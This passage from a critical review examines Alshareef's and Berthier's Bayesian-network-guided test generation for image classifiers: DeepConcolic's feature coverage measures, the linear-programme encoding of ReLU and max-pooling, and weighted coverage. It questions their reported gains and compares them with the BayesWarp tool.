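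Alshareef also concludes that the Bayesian network is more robust to the attacks than the neural network. On CIFAR-10 it is 8 to 19 points more accurate on attacked images, but 18 points less accurate on clean ones. On MNIST it is less accurate under all three attacks, although its accuracy falls by less on average. The MNIST attacks were also oddly weak. DeepFool is meant to keep changing an image until the label changes, but the neural network still classified 89.39% of the resulting images correctly, and Alshareef does not explain why.

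All these attacks were designed to mislead the neural network's final layer. Some may fail against the Bayesian network because it classifies differently, using coarse intervals of feature values. A fair comparison would also include attacks designed against the Bayesian network. Alshareef expects these to be harder because dividing a feature into intervals leaves no useful gradient to follow. But an attacker could follow the gradient of the feature's value before it is divided into intervals and push the value over the nearest boundary. This should not be difficult, since the features are linear in the layer's values.

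### Weights from changed predictions

Alshareef also uses the classifier to weigh features, and this method at least involves the labels. The program shifts one feature of every test image to a neighbouring interval and counts how many predicted labels change. The test used two features from each of three layers, five intervals, and a label node linked to all six features. The weights ranged from 0.067 to 0.247 on MNIST and from 0.133 to 0.208 on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, a feature of the last layer had the largest weight.

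These weights depend on how the label node is attached. When Alshareef linked it only to the last layer, shifting a feature from an earlier layer changed no labels, and accuracy stayed at 73.9%. That feature may still matter to the neural network, whose later layers depend on it, but testing this would require intervening inside the neural network.

Alshareef sees the differences between the prediction-based weights as support for the earlier sensitivity weights. The published figures allow a rough check on the six features that have the same layer and number in both sets of experiments. With correlation distance, the rank correlation between the two kinds of weight works out at 0.54 on MNIST and 0.09 on CIFAR-10. This is little support, though six features are too few to settle the matter, and the Bayesian networks differed in size and perhaps in other settings.

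The thesis then uses the prediction-based weights to choose a distance measure that ranks the features similarly. In its example, five measures match: correlation distance, L2 distance, mean squared error, its square root, and a measure based on the goodness of fit. All except correlation distance are calculated from the same sum of squared differences, so they always rank the features identically, which leaves only two distinct matches. If a distance is chosen because it agrees with the prediction-based weights, that agreement is not independent evidence for either.

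## Generating tests from the Bayesian network

Generating tests requires less of the Bayesian network than classifying images does. The program only has to identify intervals that the existing tests rarely or never reach, and compute an image that reaches one of them.

### One round of the loop

Berthier and colleagues extended DeepConcolic to raise BFCov and BFdCov, which measure how many feature intervals, and how many dependences between successive layers, a test set covers. The tool draws some random images that the neural network classifies correctly and fills the Bayesian network's tables from them. Then it repeats these steps:

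1. Find an interval whose probability in the tables is below the threshold ε. This is the target.
2. Pick the existing test whose value for that feature is closest to either end of the interval.
3. Solve a linear programme for a new image that puts the feature inside the interval and differs as little as possible from the chosen test. The difference between two images is the largest change to any one pixel.
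4. Run the neural network on the new image. Keep the image if it is close enough to the original to pass as a realistic input and, optionally, if its feature value is closer to the target than before.
5. If the label has changed, report an adversarial example. Otherwise, allow later rounds to start from the new image.
6. Update the tables and stop if coverage is complete.

To raise BFdCov, the tool targets an entry in a conditional probability table. The new image's values for the child feature and all its parents must then fall in the intervals that define that entry.

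A linear programme accepts only linear constraints. PCA and ICA features are linear in the layer's neuron values, so a target such as "the feature lies between 3 and 5" becomes two linear inequalities on those values. Distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel because linear constraints can express this, but not the number of changed pixels. The programme adds one variable t, requires every pixel to change by at most t in either direction, and minimises t.

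### Why a new image can miss its target

The linear programme also has to describe the neural network, from the pixels up to the target layer. The weighted sums are already linear, but two other operations are not: ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small group of neurons.

For ReLU, Berthier and colleagues give two inequalities, which require a neuron's output to be at least its weighted sum and at least zero. The true output satisfies both, but so does any larger value. Suppose a pixel has value 0.5, a neuron computes the pixel minus 0.6, and the feature is three times the neuron's output. The weighted sum is −0.1, so the true output and the feature are both 0. To bring the feature up to 0.6, the pixel would have to rise to 0.8. But the two inequalities also allow an output of 0.2 with the pixel still at 0.5. The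 linear programme then returns the unchanged image as a solution, even though the feature in the real network is still 0.

Alshareef instead describes the constraints as requiring the new image to have the same active and inactive neurons as the chosen test. This describes ReLU exactly but rules out some good solutions. In the example, the neuron is inactive and would have to stay inactive, so the linear programme has no solution, even though a pixel value of 0.8 would work.

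The tool handles max-pooling similarly. It records which neuron in each group had the largest value for the chosen test and requires the same neuron to have the largest value for the new image. This excludes every image for which a different neuron is largest, so the tool may find no solution, or one that changes the image more than necessary.

In preliminary experiments, Berthier and colleagues found that the new image often missed its target interval and could even end up further from it than the original. They attribute this to approximations introduced by the feature mapping, but a linear mapping can't be the cause. Although it discards most of the information about a layer, the target concerns only the feature value, which the inequalities compute exactly from the layer's neuron values. A miss therefore means that the neuron values in the linear programme differ from those in the real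 network, which the loose ReLU inequalities allow. If the tool fixes the activation pattern instead, as Alshareef describes, rounding would be a more likely cause. Small errors matter here because the smallest sufficient change usually puts the feature right at the edge of the interval.

Berthier and colleagues use two remedies. They keep images that get closer to the target without reaching it, because rejecting every miss soon left the tool with no new starting points. They also add a constraint that holds the layer's other features at their original values. They compared 40 runs with this constraint to 40 without it. With the constraint, new images were closer to their targets overall, but they had not moved noticeably further toward them from the original images. On a network with max-pooling, the constraint made hardly any difference, which Berthier and colleagues attribute to the max-pooling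 encoding.

These results don't support blaming the feature mapping, because the extra constraint also limits the neuron values that the linear programme can assign. An easy direct check would be to compare the linear programme's neuron values with the real network's, layer by layer, to see where they first differ.

### The 2021 experiments

Berthier and colleagues ran the tool on two small MNIST networks, the digit reader from the earlier sections and a version of it with max-pooling. They targeted the layers with 42 and 10 neurons and varied the number of features, how they found them, and how they divided them into intervals. They plotted 360 runs for each of the two measures. Each run lasted up to 100 rounds and started from 10, 100 or 1,000 images.

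In the BFCov runs, between 10% and 60% of the rounds produced a new test. More new tests did not mean more coverage, which rose in steps separated by long plateaus, as one would expect if many new tests approach an interval without reaching it. PCA and ICA gave similar results. Many of the BFdCov runs ended before 100 rounds, some because the tool had already tried every available pair of target and starting image.

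Most of the adversarial examples appeared within the first 30 to 40 rounds, and most came from runs with extended intervals. This fits the authors' expectation that a network behaves unusually when a feature leaves its training range. But the distance alone might explain the errors, since they did not also push images equally far along random directions.

Berthier and colleagues compare their method with neuron-based testing only by showing a few of their adversarial examples next to one that an earlier version of DeepConcolic found by targeting neurons. The older example has fine-grained changes scattered over its pixels, whereas the new ones seem to change the parts of the image that matter for the targeted feature. So few images aren't enough to establish such a difference. Berthier and colleagues also state that concolic testing is provably more efficient than random generation at reaching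 high coverage, but they include no runs of random generation.

### Aiming at the features with the largest weights

In 2023, Alshareef and colleagues added the importance weights from the previous section. WFCov multiplies each feature's share of covered intervals by its weight and adds up the results, whereas BFCov counts all features equally. WFdCov does the same for dependences, with the weights rescaled to sum to one over the features that have parents. The tool also now targets uncovered intervals of the feature with the largest weight first.

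They first ran the unweighted version on a Fashion-MNIST and a CIFAR-10 classifier. They took two to five features from each of three layers, used four ways of dividing them into intervals, and started from 10 or 100 images. Of the 256 runs, 254 did not reach full coverage after 100 rounds, and the median final coverage was about 0.87. Alshareef and colleagues worry that the remaining 0.13 might include vital parts of the network. It might also consist of intervals that no realistic image can reach.

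Many runs started at a coverage of 0.33 and stayed there. This is probably because one of the four ways of cutting gives each feature only one ordinary interval besides the two extended ones, so ordinary images cover one interval out of three. In Alshareef's detailed results for Fashion-MNIST, all 16 BFCov runs with this setting started at 0.3333, and 13 never improved.

The other settings did not do much better. Coverage rose in only 16 of these 64 BFCov runs. The same results allow a rough comparison with simply using more ordinary images, because each of 32 combinations of settings was run once starting from ten images and once starting from 100. In 20 combinations, the 100 images had higher coverage before any generation than the ten images reached after 100 rounds. The two were equal in 11 combinations, and the generated tests had higher coverage in one. A run of 100 rounds typically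 took about 24 minutes, whereas drawing another 90 images takes almost no time. However, the generator can also find adversarial examples, which a sample of correctly classified images can't contain.

### Did the weights lead to better tests?

Alshareef and colleagues conclude that the weighted measures "achieved higher testing coverage than the original metrics". Their paper covers a single case, on Fashion-MNIST, with ten starting images and three PCA features from each of three layers. Each feature has five ordinary and two extended intervals, for a total of 63.

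| | Unweighted run | Weighted run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.810 (51/63) | 0.841 |
| Final score | 0.841 (53/63) | 0.896 |
| New intervals reached | 2 | 3 |
| New tests with unchanged label | 25 | 27 |
| Adversarial examples | 1 | 3 |

The weighted run finishes 0.055 higher, but it was already 0.031 ahead before the tool generated any tests. If all intervals count equally, the weighted run gained 3/63 (0.048) and the unweighted run gained 2/63 (0.032), a difference of one interval. Two of the three intervals the weighted run reached belong to a feature whose weight, 0.111, is the same as it would be if all nine features counted equally.

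The starting score of 51/63 is puzzling. Only 45 of the 63 intervals are ordinary, so the ten starting images would have to reach at least six extended intervals, which lie outside the range of the 20,000 images used to set up the Bayesian network. The chance that ten similar images reach even one extended interval is about 1%. Alshareef does not explain this. Perhaps the software counts intervals differently from the written definition, in which case the absolute scores are less informative than the changes in them.

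WFCov and BFCov are different scales, so a higher weighted score alone doesn't show that the tests are better. The same test set can score higher on WFCov simply because the intervals it covers belong to features with large weights. For the runs with a single ordinary interval, the weighting can't explain the higher starting scores of the weighted runs, although Alshareef and colleagues attribute them to it. If every feature has one third of its intervals covered, any weighted average of those shares is also one third.

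The problem is worse for the combined measures, where they report a "significant improvement". BFxCov multiplies the two kinds of coverage, whereas WFCovTot, the weighted measure used in the experiments, averages them for each feature that has parents. If both kinds of coverage are 0.8 for every feature, the product is 0.64 and the average is 0.8. With equal weights, WFCovTot is never lower than BFxCov for the same test set. Some of the improvement would therefore appear even if the tool had generated the same tests.

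There is a fairer comparison, because both WFCov and BFCov rise only when a test reaches a new interval. With ten starting images, the score rose in 22 of the 32 weighted Fashion-MNIST runs, but in only 8 of the 32 unweighted ones. This does suggest that the weighted version reaches new intervals more often. Each combination of settings has only one run of each kind, however, with its own random starting images. (Many results for the weighted runs with 100 starting images coincide with those for the unweighted runs. The two sets may not be independent, so they are no help here.)

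Neither version was clearly better at finding adversarial examples. In the same runs with ten starting images, the unweighted version found 22 among 1,041 new tests, and the weighted version found 12 among 1,135. But 16 of the 22 came from just two runs, so the weighted version could easily have found more.

A proper comparison would start both versions from the same images, repeat each run several times, and score every test set with both measures. Even then, reaching the features with the largest weights would be useful only if those weights reflect how important the features are in the neural network, and the evidence for that is weak.

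### Beyond coverage

Berthier, Alshareef and their colleagues evaluate their tests mainly by coverage and by whether they include adversarial examples. They don't compare the generator with random changes to images, check whether higher coverage correlates with finding more misclassified natural images, or check whether retraining on the generated tests improves the network. Alshareef leaves it to future work to compare the generator with others and to find out whether its tests are more natural and diverse than those from neuron-based methods.

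*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents an example of such an evaluation, BayesWarp, which looks for many different failures instead of trying to raise coverage. Despite its name, BayesWarp uses no Bayesian network. It finds the regions of an image that most influence the network's output and changes only those. It chooses each change using a statistical model, updated after every attempt, and favours changes that look promising or whose effect is uncertain. It targets each alternative label in turn, with a fixed number of attempts for each, so that it doesn't keep finding the same mistake.

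Duan and colleagues tested six networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, making up to 10,000 changes to each of 100 starting images. On ResNet18, a CIFAR-10 network, the best version of BayesWarp found over a quarter more failures than NSGen, a generator guided by neurons, even though its neuron coverage was lower (54.8% against 67.8%). Retraining ResNet18 on 1,000 of the failures raised its accuracy on ordinary test images by 0.41 percentage points, whereas retraining it on examples from AutoAttack, a standard adversarial attack, lowered that accuracy by 2.27 points.

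They also replaced the guided search with random changes to the same regions. On ResNet18, this produced failures for 5% of the starting images, compared with all of them for the full method. The random version found almost exactly 5% as many failures as the full method on each of the six networks, which is strangely regular for measured results.

Duan and colleagues count any change of label as a failure, though some of their altered images may no longer clearly show the original object. They do not compare BayesWarp with DeepConcolic, and the two sets of experiments differ too much in networks and numbers of attempts to show which tool finds more errors. But the random baseline and the retraining test would both work for DeepConcolic, and starting with the small MNIST networks of 2021 would need little computation.
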